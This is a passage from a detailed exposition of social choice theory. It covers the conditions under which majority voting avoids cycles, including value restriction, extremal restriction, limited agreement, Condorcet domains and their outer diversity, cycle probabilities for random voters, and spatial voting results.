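With five voters, s is 1 and the construction gives the second committee. With 101 voters, it gives a split of 50, 50 and 1. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, use the same construction to show how little it takes to lose the guarantee. The first two orderings are both single-peaked on a line running from x through y to z, and only the remaining voter ranks the middle option, y, last. So 100 of the 101 voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, and there is still a cycle. But the cycle depends on a near tie, since x beats y and z beats x by one vote each.

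Puppe and Slinko use the term "Condorcet domain" for a set of strict orderings that can never produce a majority cycle, however many voters hold each ordering. A set of strict orderings is a Condorcet domain exactly when it satisfies value restriction. Elkind and colleagues warn that this equivalence is easy to misread as a claim about single profiles.

### Hou's counterexample

Two publications in 1969 claimed to settle which conditions majority voting needs to avoid inconsistency. In *The Simple Majority Decision Rule*, Inada (1969) gave what he described as a complete catalogue of the lists of orderings that never lead to inconsistency, whichever ordering each voter picks from the list. Sen and the economist Prasanta Pattanaik gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a "set of individual orderings". Both publications included value restriction and other conditions, some of which matter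 when voters rank options as tied.

Hou (2022), in *A counter example to the theorems of social preference transitivity*, argued that both were incomplete and that researchers should look for new conditions. The counterexample is the first committee, with three voters for x, y, z and one for each of the other two orderings. Hou found that it violates every condition in Inada's catalogue and all three of Sen and Pattanaik's, yet its majority ranking is transitive.

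The arithmetic is correct, but the example does not contradict Inada. His catalogue deals with lists from which each voter may choose any ordering, and the list in Hou's example is unsafe because five voters choosing from it can also split 2, 2 and 1 and produce a cycle. A counterexample would need a list that violates every condition yet produces no cycle however the voters divide. For strict orderings and an odd number of voters, the proof above rules out such a list.

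Sen and Pattanaik's wording is easier to misread, since a "set of individual orderings" could mean the orderings that voters may hold or the ones they actually hold. They cannot have meant to exclude Hou's example, because Hou verifies its transitivity with a rule from their own paper. Under that rule, if more than half of the concerned voters share an ordering, majority voting gives a transitive ranking whatever the others think. Three of Hou's five voters share the ordering x, y, z.

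The economist Satish Jain calls this kind of necessity "Inada-type". In *Domain Conditions and Social Rationality*, Jain (2021) defines a condition as Inada-type necessary if every set of orderings that violates it allows at least one profile with an intransitive result, and notes in a footnote that this is not logical necessity. In *The Method of Majority Decision*, Jain (2022) first proves exact conditions on single profiles, then derives the Inada-type conditions from them.

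### The exact condition for one profile

An exact condition has to take account of how many voters hold each ordering. The count is simpler than it looks, because opposite orderings cancel. A voter with x, y, z and a voter with z, y, x disagree about every pair, so together they leave every majority margin unchanged. With strict orderings, only three numbers therefore matter in each triple:

- p is the number of voters with x, y, z minus the number with z, y, x.
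- q is the number with y, z, x minus the number with x, z, y.
- r is the number with z, x, y minus the number with y, x, z.

The margin of x over y is p − q + r, that of y over z is p + q − r, and that of z over x is q + r − p. A forward cycle occurs when all three margins are positive, which means that each of p, q and r is smaller than the sum of the other two. This is also the condition for three lengths to form a triangle. A backward cycle occurs when each of −p, −q and −r is smaller than the sum of the other two.

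Elsholtz and List state the result for strict orderings and an odd number of voters. Majority voting produces a cycle if and only if some triple meets both of these conditions:

- p, q and r are all positive or all negative.
- Ignoring signs, each is less than half of their total.

For the two committees, the numbers are:

| | p | q | r | Half of the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First committee | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | transitive, because p is more than half |
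| Second committee | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | cycle, because all three are less than half |

A value-restricted triple never meets the condition on signs. It lacks at least one ordering from the forward group, so at least one of the three numbers is zero or negative. It also lacks at least one ordering from the backward group, so at least one number is zero or positive. For example, the three numbers for the triple a, b, c from the committee with four options are 0, 1 and −2.

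Elsholtz and List doubt that Sen's condition has an attractive generalisation. They call a condition simple if it depends only on which orderings occur, not on how many voters hold each one, and suggest that value restriction is the most general simple condition available. The argument for necessity supports this suggestion if the size of the electorate is not fixed in advance. When a set of strict orderings contains Condorcet's pattern, majority voting produces a cycle if large and nearly equal numbers of voters hold the three orderings in the pattern and one voter holds each of the others. No simple condition that admits such a set can therefore guarantee transitivity.

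### Net value restriction

Feld and Grofman build on the same cancellation. For each pair of opposite orderings, they keep only the more common one and call its surplus of voters a net preference. This leaves at most three orderings in each triple. Majority voting is transitive if and only if, in every triple, the remaining orderings are single-peaked or a majority of the remaining voters share one ordering.

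Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, call the two possibilities net value restriction and net preference majority. A triple satisfies net value restriction if the orderings that remain after cancellation are value-restricted. Feld and Grofman could write "single-peaked" instead of "value-restricted" because the two conditions coincide after cancellation. If the remaining orderings do not form Condorcet's pattern, some option is never ranked worst. For example, if the orderings x, y, z; y, z, x; and y, x, z remain, that option is y. Regenwetter and colleagues add that neither net value restriction nor net preference majority is necessary once preferences can take more general forms than strict orderings.

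Net value restriction can hold even when ordinary value restriction fails completely. Suppose that, of seven voters, two rank the alternatives x, y, z and one holds each of the other five orderings, so every cell in the test's table is occupied. Six of the voters form pairs with opposite orderings, which cancel out. The remaining voter's ordering, x, y, z, becomes the majority ranking, with each pairwise vote decided by 4 to 3.

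New voters can also break a cycle without anyone changing their mind. If two people who rank y, x, z join the second committee, r falls from 1 to −1. The three numbers no longer have the same sign, and the majority ranking of the seven voters is y, x, z.

Feld and Grofman expect this to help in large electorates. If most voters rank the options at random, their opposite orderings roughly cancel, and a small group with coherent preferences determines the result. The group cannot be too small, because the cancellation is not exact. If a million voters each pick one of the six orderings at random, the counts for two opposite orderings typically differ by several hundred. A coherent group of 10,000, or one per cent, would easily outweigh that difference, but a group of 100 would not.

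Both net conditions depend on the number of voters with each ordering, so neither gives the kind of guarantee that value restriction does. Anyone who relies on them has to check them again whenever those numbers change. In practice, it is less work to recount the pairwise votes, which settles the same question.

### Profiles that almost pass

Bredereck and colleagues think real elections are almost never value-restricted, because some maverick voters usually spoil any structure in the profile. They therefore measure how far a profile is from being value-restricted by the smallest number of voters, or of options, that would have to be removed to make it so.

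Both numbers are hard to compute. Deciding whether removing at most k voters is enough is NP-complete, and so is the same question for options. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the profile's size, and a method that did would give similarly fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Bredereck and colleagues prove NP-completeness by translating a standard hard problem, vertex cover, into voters and options. The task in vertex cover is to pick the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one end among them.

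The difficulty depends on which structure the remaining profile should have. The only new structure in the table is single-crossing preferences. A profile is single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for every pair of options, all the voters who prefer one option stand on one side of all those who prefer the other.

| Desired structure | Removing the fewest voters | Removing the fewest options |
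|---|---|---|
| Value-restricted | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Single-peaked | NP-complete | fast method exists |
| Single-caved | NP-complete | fast method exists |
| Group-separable | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Single-crossing | fast method exists | NP-complete |

The fast methods still give upper limits for value restriction. Every single-crossing or single-peaked profile is value-restricted, so making a profile value-restricted never requires removing more voters than making it single-crossing, or more options than making it single-peaked.

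For strict orderings, a simple procedure approximates the minimum number of voters to remove. It finds three voters who form Condorcet's pattern on some triple, removes all three, and repeats until the profile passes. Any solution must remove at least one voter from each of these groups of three, so the procedure never removes more than three times the minimum. It also works for options, by removing all three options of each triple that fails. For a small group, a computer can find the exact answer by testing every subset, of which a committee of 15 has 32,768.

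A profile can be a small distance from value restriction and still have a cycle. The profile with 50, 50 and 1 voters has a cycle, although removing one voter would make it value-restricted. The distance is best used to find the source of the problem, since a group can hardly ignore a member's ballot for violating the restriction. Withdrawing an option may be more acceptable, and it leaves every pairwise vote among the other options unchanged.

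Removing a voter can also leave an even number of voters, while Sen's theorem requires an odd number when orderings are strict. If the second committee loses its only voter with the ranking z, x, y, the remaining four rankings are value-restricted. Two voters rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x. The cycle is gone, but the majority ranking is still not transitive, because x ties with both y and z at 2 to 2 while y beats z by 4 to 0.

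## Ties, indifference and even numbers of voters

The last example had four voters, but majority voting can fail to rank a value-restricted triple transitively with only two. Suppose one voter ranks the options c, a, b and the other ranks them a, b, c. Both prefer a to b, so a wins that vote by 2 to 0. They disagree about b against c and about c against a, so both of those votes are tied 1 to 1. The ranking is not transitive, because c ties with both a and b but a beats b.

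The two orderings pass Sen's test easily, since a is never worst, b is never best and c is never in the middle. The only reason the theorem doesn't cover them is that the number of voters is even.

The result is still quasi-transitive, because its only strict preference is a over b. Neither a nor c loses to any other option, so the group can reasonably choose either. But voting on the options one after another can lead to a bad choice. If the group starts with a and the chair breaks every tie in favour of the challenger, c ties with a and replaces it, and then b ties with c and replaces it. The group ends up with b, although both voters prefer a to b.

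### Which voters have to be odd in number

The counterexample to Black in Mintz-Woo shows that an odd number of voters does not prevent the problem if some voters are indifferent. One voter ranks the options b, a, c, another ranks them a, c, b, and a third is indifferent among all three, so only two of the three voters are concerned. The preferences of the first two are single-peaked on a line with a in the middle. Option a beats c by 2 to 0, but a ties with b and b ties with c, so the majority ranking is not transitive.

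Elsholtz and List instead require that, for every pair of options, an odd number of voters have a preference between the two. This rules out tied majority votes and is slightly easier to check than Sen's requirement. Neither requirement implies the other. If three voters each put a different option first and tie the remaining two, all three are concerned about the triple, but only two have a preference on each pair. Elsholtz and List show the converse with six voters and four options, where each voter ties a different one of the six pairs. On each pair, five voters have a preference, but all six are concerned about every triple.

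Since Sen's proof needs oddness only to exclude an even split, transitivity fails in a value-restricted triple only if all of the following hold:

- Half of the concerned voters put one option strictly above the other two.
- The other half put that option strictly below the other two.
- The vote between the other two options is not a tie.

The option that splits the voters is c in the first example and b in the counterexample to Black. In both cases it ties with the other two options, so the triple contains only one strict preference. Value restriction therefore guarantees quasi-transitivity for any number of voters.

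Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, suggests that a candidate whom every voter either violently likes or violently dislikes might never be ranked in the middle. A group with such a candidate and an even number of voters should check for an exact split.

### Three goals for a majority ranking

Whether a failure of transitivity matters depends on what the group needs. There are three possible goals, from the most demanding to the least:

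- A transitive ranking, in which ties behave like equality.
- A quasi-transitive ranking, in which only strict preference has to be transitive.
- At least one best option in every finite set, meaning an option that does at least as well as each of the others in a pairwise vote.

The third goal is the same as having no cycle of strict preferences of any length, a property called acyclicity. The survey *Collective Choice for Simple Preferences* credits this equivalence to a 1970 lemma by Sen.

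Majority voting can give every set of options a best option without being quasi-transitive. Suppose one voter ranks the options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third puts z first and ties x and y. Then y beats z by 2 to 1 and z beats x by 2 to 1, but x and y tie at 1 to 1. Quasi-transitivity fails because it would require y to beat x. Every set still has a best option, and y is the best of the three.

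Jain warns that acyclicity cannot be checked one triple at a time. For example, if four voters have the orderings w, x, y, z; x, y, z, w; y, z, w, x; and z, w, x, y, then w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w, each by 3 to 1, while w ties with y and x ties with z. Every set of three has a best option, but the full set has none. Transitivity and quasi-transitivity can be checked by triples, since each holds for the whole set if it holds for every triple.

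Aiming for the third goal instead of the second gains nothing for a group that wants a guarantee whatever the number of voters. Fishburn proves that any set of orderings that can break quasi-transitivity can also produce a cycle. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, but x and z tie. Somebody must prefer z to x. Otherwise the tie would mean that everyone was indifferent between x and z, so the two would do equally well against y, but x beats y and z loses to it. Take two copies of every voter and add one more copy of somebody who prefers z to x. Doubling the voters makes every winning margin at least two votes, so the extra voter cannot overturn either win but does make z beat x, which completes a cycle.

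The example with three voters can be extended to five to produce a majority cycle. If two voters rank the options x, y, z, one ranks them y, z, x, and two put z above a tie between x and y, then x beats y by 2 to 1, y beats z by 3 to 2, and z beats x by 3 to 2.

### Extremal restriction

Extremal restriction is an alternative to value restriction under which majority voting gives a transitive ranking with any number of voters, odd or even. A triple of options satisfies it if, for every strict ordering x, y, z that some voter holds, everyone who prefers z to x holds the exact reverse, z, y, x.

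For example, let x and z be the plans of two rival factions and y a compromise:

| Voters | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 2 | x, then y, then z |
| 1 | z, then y, then x |
| 2 | y, then x = z |
| 1 | x = z, then y |

Each faction ranks the compromise, y, second. The other three voters care only about whether y is chosen and are indifferent between x and z. Each option is best for somebody, middle for somebody and worst for somebody, so the triple fails value restriction. The majority ranking is still transitive, even with six voters and a tie. Options x and y tie 3 to 3, y beats z 4 to 2, and x beats z 2 to 1, so x and y share first place, with z below them.

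A triple can satisfy extremal restriction in three ways, and a short argument covers each.

First, it may be that no voter ranks the three options strictly. Every concerned voter then divides them into an upper group and a lower group, as if approving of some and not the others. A voter who approves of both x and y, or of neither, doesn't affect the vote between them, so x beats y exactly when more voters approve of x than of y. The majority ranking is therefore the order of the approval totals.

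Second, somebody may rank the options x, y, z while nobody prefers z to x. Then x beats z, and transitivity could fail only if y did at least as well as x and z did at least as well as y. Each voter gets a score on each of these two comparisons, as in Sen's proof. Only a voter who prefers z to x could have a positive total, so no voter's total is positive. A voter who ranks them x, y, z has a total of −2, so the sum over all voters is negative and the two results cannot both occur.

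Third, both x, y, z and its reverse may occur. Everyone else must then tie x and z. Let p be the number of voters with x, y, z minus the number with z, y, x. Let d be the number who put x and z together above y minus the number who put them together below it. The margins are:

- x over z: p
- x over y: p + d
- y over z: p − d

If p is zero, x and z tie and do equally well against y. If p is positive, x beats z, and transitivity could fail only if p + d and p − d were both zero or less. This is impossible because their sum, 2p, is positive. If p is negative, the same argument works with x and z exchanged. In the table, p is 1 and d is −1.

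Extremal restriction is also necessary if a set of orderings must give a transitive ranking for every number of voters. Suppose one permitted ordering is x, y, z and another puts z above x without being the exact reverse. If one voter holds each ordering, x and z tie. The second ordering must be z, x, y; y, z, x; z first with x and y tied; or y and z tied with x last. In each case, y ties with one of x and z but not the other, so the result is not transitive.

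To give this guarantee, extremal restriction has to rule out much more than value restriction does when orderings are strict. It allows at most two of the six orderings of any triple, while value restriction allows up to four.

### Limited agreement

Limited agreement requires every triple to contain two options, x and y, such that every voter considers x at least as good as y. It is weaker than unanimity because some or all voters may be indifferent between the two. It could arise if y is the same product as x at a higher price and some voters don't care about the price.

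Suppose four voters hold these orderings:

| Voter | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, then y, then z |
| 2 | x, then z, then y |
| 3 | x = y, then z |
| 4 | z, then x = y |

Nobody prefers y to x. The triple fails value restriction because every option takes every position. It also fails extremal restriction because voter 4 prefers z to x but does not hold the reverse of voter 1's ordering. Yet x beats y by 2 to 0 and z by 3 to 1, and y and z tie at 2 to 2, so the majority ranking is transitive.

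The scoring argument explains why. If every voter is indifferent between x and y, the two do equally well against z. Otherwise x beats y, and transitivity fails only if y does at least as well as z and z does at least as well as x. A voter's total on those two comparisons can be positive only if the voter prefers y to x, which no voter here does. So every total must be zero, which means that half of the concerned voters put z strictly first and half put it strictly last.

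This is the same even split as before. Limited agreement therefore guarantees quasi-transitivity for any number of voters, and full transitivity if the number of concerned voters is odd. The two voters with c, a, b and a, b, c both prefer a to b, so they satisfy limited agreement, and their example shows that the condition doesn't guarantee more.

### The 1969 theorems

Sen and Pattanaik (1969), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, used these three conditions to settle what majority voting can guarantee. They called a rule that always leaves at least one best option a social decision function. In the table, each condition has to hold in every triple:

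| Goal, for any number of voters | Voters may have ties | Strict orderings only |
|---|---|---|
| At least one best option in every set | Value restriction, extremal restriction or limited agreement: necessary and sufficient | Value restriction: necessary and sufficient |
| Quasi-transitive ranking | The same | The same |
| Transitive ranking | Extremal restriction: necessary and sufficient | Extremal restriction: necessary and sufficient. Value restriction: necessary but not sufficient |

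The middle row follows from Fishburn's argument about doubling the voters. In the first two rows, different triples may satisfy different conditions. "Necessary" has the sense explained earlier, so Hou's single profile is not a counterexample. Hou omits the word "strict" when restating the theorem on value restriction and best options, but the theorem holds only for strict orderings.

The column for strict orderings is simpler because any set of strict orderings that meets either of the other two conditions also meets value restriction. Extremal restriction leaves at most two orderings in a triple, so no option can appear in all three positions. Under limited agreement, everyone ranks some option x above another option y, so x is never worst.

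The patterns in the 1969 catalogue by Inada correspond closely to Sen and Pattanaik's conditions:

| Inada's pattern | What it requires in a triple | Number of voters | Related condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dichotomous | Nobody ranks all three options strictly | Any | Extremal restriction |
| Echoic | If somebody ranks x, y, z, nobody prefers z to x | Any | Extremal restriction |
| Antagonistic | If somebody ranks x, y, z, everyone else holds that ordering or its reverse, or ties x and z | Any | Extremal restriction |
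| Value-restricted | Some option is never best, never middle or never worst for any concerned voter | Odd | Value restriction |
| Taboo | Nobody ties all three, and every voter puts x best or y worst | Odd | Limited agreement |

The first three patterns are the three cases in the proof above. When all voters are concerned, taboo preferences amount to limited agreement, since anyone who ranks x best or y worst, even in a tie, considers x at least as good as y.

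These conditions can be stricter than necessary for a committee of known size. If a set of orderings does not guarantee transitivity, two voters with orderings from that set are always enough to produce a failure. Fishburn shows that a failure of quasi-transitivity can require five voters, and a cycle can require nine. The case that requires nine involves three orderings. Three voters rank the options x, y, z, four put z above a tie between x and y, and two put y above a tie between x and z. Then x beats y by 3 to 2, y beats z by 5 to 4, and z beats x by 4 to 3. No group of eight or fewer voters with only these three orderings can produce a cycle.

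Jain therefore gives separate conditions for different numbers of voters. If the number is fixed and even, extremal restriction is still necessary and sufficient for transitivity. For quasi-transitivity, Jain gives one condition for three voters, another for four and a third for five or more.

### Voters who cannot tell similar options apart

All of these results assume that a voter's indifference is transitive. Fishburn doubts that it usually is. In one of his examples, Mr Jones favours spending about $1,000 on a project. He prefers $1,060 to $1,070, but is indifferent between $900 and $1,060 and between $900 and $1,070. His preferences are not an ordering, because transitive indifference would require him to be indifferent between $1,060 and $1,070 as well.

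Voters whose indifference is not transitive can produce a cycle more easily. Suppose one voter ranks the options x, y, z, and two others prefer z to x but are indifferent between x and y and between y and z. Then x beats y by 1 to 0, y beats z by 1 to 0, and z beats x by 2 to 1. This cycle needs only two kinds of voter, but when indifference is transitive, a cycle among three options needs at least three different orderings. A group choosing among closely spaced amounts can reduce the risk by offering fewer, more distinct ones.

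In *Free Triples, Large Indifference Classes and the Majority Rule*, Barberà and Ehlers (2007) study voters who are indifferent between some options because they cannot tell them apart. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for majority voting to be quasi-transitive in this setting, and find that these conditions are independent of the earlier restrictions.

### Rules other than majority decision

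The proof for strict orderings uses only two facts about majorities: a majority wins each pairwise vote, and any two majorities share a member. So any other voting rule whose winning groups have both properties also gives a transitive ranking when voters' strict orderings are value-restricted.

A committee of four can let its chair break ties by following the chair's own ordering. A winning group is then either any three members or the chair and one other, and any two such groups overlap. Weighted voting works in the same way if the weights add up to an odd number. The chair's ordering must belong to the value-restricted set. If an outsider with the ordering b, c, a breaks ties between two voters with the orderings c, a, b and a, b, c, the result is Condorcet's cycle.

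Other rules set a higher threshold for winning. Absolute majority rule requires the support of more than half of all voters, and some rules require two-thirds. If neither option reaches the threshold, the two count as tied.

Value restriction makes the ranking quasi-transitive under these rules, whether the number of voters is odd or even. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. The group that prefers x to y must include somebody who considers z at least as good as x, because otherwise that group would make x beat z. For the same reason, the group that prefers y to z must include somebody who considers z at least as good as x. The two groups also overlap, so somebody prefers x to y and y to z. Between them, these three voters put every option in every position, which value restriction forbids.

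An odd number of voters does not guarantee full transitivity when a win requires more than a simple majority. Suppose a group of five requires four votes for one option to beat another. Three members rank the options x, y, z, and two rank them y, z, x. Then x ties with both y and z, because it gets only three votes against each, but y beats z by 5 to 0.

A higher threshold can nevertheless prevent a cycle when single-peaked preferences have flat stretches. In the earlier example with five voters, two ranked the options x, y, z, one ranked them y, z, x, and two put z above a tie between x and y. With the options on a line in the order x, y, z, nobody's preference rises again after falling, but the last two voters are indifferent between x and y even though y is closer to z. Majority decision gives a cycle. Absolute majority rule requires three votes, so the 2 to 1 vote for x over y no longer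 counts as a win, and y is unbeaten.

This works in general. At least half of the voters have a favourite at or to the left of the median favourite point, and they consider the median at least as good as any option to its right. At most half can therefore prefer an option on the right, which is too few to beat the median. The same holds for options on the left.

### Choosing a condition to check

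The first four rows of the table give the check for majority decision, and the last row gives the check for stricter thresholds. Each condition has to hold in every triple.

| Situation | Condition to check | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Strict orderings, even number of voters | Value restriction | A quasi-transitive ranking and at least one best option in every set |
| Ties, with an odd number of concerned voters in every triple | Value restriction, extremal restriction or limited agreement | A transitive ranking |
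| Ties, with an even number of concerned voters in some triple | Value restriction, extremal restriction or limited agreement | A quasi-transitive ranking, which is also transitive unless an option splits the concerned voters of a triple evenly between first and last |
| Unknown turnout, and the group needs a transitive ranking | Extremal restriction | A transitive ranking for any number of voters |
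| A win requires more than half, or two-thirds, of all voters | Value restriction | A quasi-transitive ranking and at least one best option in every set |

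## How often real preferences meet the condition

The share of possible orderings that value restriction allows shrinks quickly as the number of options grows. With three options, it allows at most four of the six orderings, and with eight, at most 224 of 40,320. The last column shows how many orderings are single-peaked on one fixed line.

| Options | Possible strict orderings | Largest Condorcet domain | Share | Single-peaked on one line |
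|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 38% | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 17% | 16 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 6% | 32 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 2% | 64 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 0.6% | 128 |

The figure for seven options was in doubt until 2023, when Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues used a supercomputer to list all the maximal Condorcet domains (*Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*). A Condorcet domain is maximal if adding any other ordering would make a cycle possible. There are 171,870,480 maximal domains for seven options, counting those that differ only in the options' names as one.

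For four to seven options, the largest domains all come from Fishburn's alternating scheme. With the options numbered along a line, the middle option of each triple is never best if its number is even and never worst if its number is odd, or the other way round. The committee of five in the earlier example follows this scheme, which is why its restrictions allow the maximum of nine orderings.

With eight options, the scheme gives 222 orderings. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, found a domain with 224 and showed that none is larger. The maximum for nine or more options is unknown. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, found larger domains than were previously known for 9 to 25 options. They also showed that the maximum grows at least as fast as 2.198ⁿ, where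 n is the number of options. An older result shows that it grows no faster than cⁿ for some constant c. The number of possible orderings eventually outgrows any such power, so the share that a Condorcet domain can include falls towards zero.

These are upper limits, and a group can reach its own limit with far fewer orderings. Akello-Egwell and colleagues list maximal domains with only four orderings for every number of options up to seven. If a group's members hold the four orderings of such a domain, any new ordering makes a cycle possible.

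### Why a larger domain can be less varied

In *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring how well a domain accommodates voters by the average distance from every possible ordering to the nearest ordering in the domain. The number of orderings in the domain is a poor measure, because the orderings may all be similar. The distance between two orderings is the number of pairs of options that they rank differently. Dividing the average distance by the total number of pairs, which is the largest possible distance, gives a number d, and the domain's outer diversity is 1 − 2d. It is 0 for a domain with one ordering and 1 for a domain with all of them.

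With three options, a value-restricted domain of four orderings leaves out two of the six possible orderings, and each of those is one swap away from an ordering in the domain. The average distance over all six is therefore 2/6. Dividing by the three pairs of options gives d = 1/9, so the outer diversity is 7/9, or about 0.78. This is the same for all nine possible restrictions.

Differences appear with more options. Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, calculated the measure for all 256,895 maximal domains for six options. The measure's correlation with the number of orderings in a domain was only 0.345. The largest domain, with 45 orderings, scores 0.538, while a group-separable domain with 32 orderings has the highest score, 0.649. On average, a voter with a randomly chosen ordering would have to reverse about 3.5 of the 15 pairwise preferences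 to fit into the larger domain, but about 2.6 to fit into the smaller one.

As an example of the smaller domain, suppose people rank six flats. Everyone puts the flat beside the airport either first or last. Among the remaining five, everyone puts the flat without a lift either first or last, and so on down to the final pair. Voters can disagree completely at each step, but in every triple one option is never in the middle.

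Among the six-option domains, those with more of these "never middle" restrictions tended to have higher outer diversity (correlation 0.714). The 45-ordering domain has no such restrictions. Its orderings form a connected cluster, meaning that a voter can get from any one to any other by swapping neighbouring options without leaving the domain. The orderings in the flats example are more spread out.

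With eight options, the earlier paper by Faliszewski and colleagues gives the record domain of 224 orderings a score of 0.435, about the same as the 128 single-peaked orderings. The domain that follows the pattern of the flats also has 128 orderings but scores 0.613. The record domain scores low partly because only four of the eight options ever come first, and only the other four ever come last.

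The flats pattern may be the most varied of all Condorcet domains, though nobody has proved this. As the number of options grows, its outer diversity falls towards one half. A voter with a random ordering would then have to reverse about a quarter of all pairwise preferences to fit the pattern.

### Voters who rank at random

If voters choose their orderings at random, the condition usually holds when there are few voters and almost never when there are many. Suppose there are three options and each of n voters is equally likely to hold any of the six strict orderings, independently of the others. Value restriction fails if all three orderings in the forward group occur, or all three in the backward group.

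The probability that nobody holds a particular ordering is (5/6)ⁿ. For two particular orderings it is (4/6)ⁿ, and for three it is (3/6)ⁿ. By inclusion and exclusion, the probability that the forward group is complete is

F = 1 − 3(5/6)ⁿ + 3(2/3)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ

The backward group has the same probability. The probability that both are complete, so that all six orderings occur, is

A = 1 − 6(5/6)ⁿ + 15(2/3)ⁿ − 20(1/2)ⁿ + 15(1/3)ⁿ − 6(1/6)ⁿ

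Value restriction holds with probability 1 − 2F + A, which simplifies to

9(2/3)ⁿ − 18(1/2)ⁿ + 15(1/3)ⁿ − 6(1/6)ⁿ

The first term comes from the nine possible restrictions, each of which allows four of the six orderings. The next table compares this probability with that of a majority cycle in the same random model.

| Voters | Value restriction holds | Majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
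| 5 | 68.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 | 39.3% | 7.5% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 8.4% |

With three voters, the two columns add up to 100%, because value restriction fails only when each ordering in Condorcet's pattern is held by one voter. With more voters, they no longer add up to 100%. Among 25 random voters, value restriction almost always fails, yet the majority ranking is transitive more than 90% of the time. The probability of a cycle stays below 9% and approaches 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8%, as the electorate grows.

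With more options, random voters are less likely to meet the condition and more likely to have no Condorcet winner. Six options, a to f, include the triples {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, which share no option, so random voters order one independently of the other. The chance that five voters meet the condition on both is therefore 68.4% squared, or about 47%, and they must also meet it on the other 18 triples. With five options, a very large electorate has about a 25% chance of having no Condorcet winner.

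The results depend on what "random" means. In *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, Lackner and Lackner (2015) quote a formula for a model in which every division of the voters among the six orderings is equally likely, which makes lopsided divisions more common. The formula implies a 3.6% chance of a cycle with three voters, rising towards 6.25% as the number of voters grows. Lackner and Lackner also show that single-peaked preferences are very unlikely when voters choose independently and all orderings are equally likely, but much more likely in models where voters tend to copy each other's orderings or stay close to a common one.

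As with Feld and Grofman's small coherent groups, even a slight common tendency can prevent cycles in a large electorate. If each of 10,001 voters has a 20% chance of holding x, y, z and a 16% chance of holding each of the other five orderings, the probability of a cycle is less than 1 in 10,000, although value restriction is practically certain to fail.

### Dividing a fixed amount

Self-interest can produce a cycle even in a group small enough to pass the test easily if its preferences were random. The earlier cake example had six slices, but three units are enough:

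| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If each person cares only about their own share, their rankings again form Condorcet's pattern.

Adding the equal division, (1, 1, 1), gives the group an option that no other division can beat. Anyone who gains from a change must receive at least two of the three units, so only one person can gain, and at least one other person must lose.

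This protection disappears when the units are smaller. With six units, at least one person always has two or more. Taking two units from that person and giving one to each of the others makes two people better off and one worse off. So if all possible divisions are available and everyone votes for their own share, every division loses to another one and there is no winner. The equal division (2, 2, 2), for example, loses to (0, 3, 3).

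### Choices with several dimensions

Many decisions involve more than one quantity, such as how much to spend on schools and how much on roads. With two quantities, each option is a point on a plane, and it is natural to assume that voters prefer points closer to their ideal. Elkind and colleagues note that such preferences can produce cycles once there are two dimensions.

For example, suppose a council considers three budgets, x (0, 0), y (4, 0) and z (2, 4), where the first number is extra spending on schools and the second is extra spending on roads, both in millions. Three members have the ideal points (1, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 3). The first ranks the budgets x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. On schools alone or roads alone, each member wants spending to be as close as possible to a favourite amount, but deciding both together produces a cycle.

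Charles Plott (1967), in *A Notion of Equilibrium and Its Possibility under Majority Rule*, showed that a point is safe from defeat by majority vote only under strict conditions on voters' positions. In the standard case, with an odd number of voters and one whose ideal is that point, the others must form pairs who want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. If one member of a pair shifts slightly to the side, some other point can defeat it.

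Davis, DeGroot and Hinich (1972), in *Social Preference Orderings and Majority Rule*, studied voters who judge options only by how far they are from the voter's ideal point. An unbeatable point must be a median in every direction, meaning any line through it has at least half of the voters' ideal points on each side, counting those on the line. If such a point exists, majority voting with an odd number of voters ranks all the options by how close they are to it.

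Suppose x is closer to m than y is. The voters who prefer x are those on x's side of the line halfway between x and y, and m is on that side too. Draw a parallel line through m. At least half of the voters are on this line or on the side away from the halfway line, and all of them prefer x. If the number of voters is odd, a majority therefore prefers x.

Without such a point, majority voting can lead from any point to any other through a series of pairwise votes, as Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976). Whoever chooses the proposals could move a group from a compromise to a budget that everyone dislikes, winning a majority at each step. The theorem assumes that any point can be proposed and that members vote sincerely every time, without looking ahead. The chair of a committee with four fixed proposals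 has much less power.

Value restriction offers little help here. Gerald Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, showed that conditions of this type fail when tastes differ even modestly and options vary continuously in several dimensions. Three voters whose ideal points form a triangle are enough to violate them. From any point inside the triangle, the voters want to move in three different directions, and there are always three nearby options that they rank in Condorcet's pattern. Kramer considered the conditions hardly less restrictive than unanimity for most purposes.

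### Evidence from surveys and elections

How often cycles occur in real groups has to be observed, because members' preferences aren't random and the group isn't free to consider every point on a plane. Elkind and colleagues cite five studies from 1970 to 1998 as evidence that cycles are rare in real elections. This doesn't show that value restriction holds, since preferences often violate it without producing a cycle.

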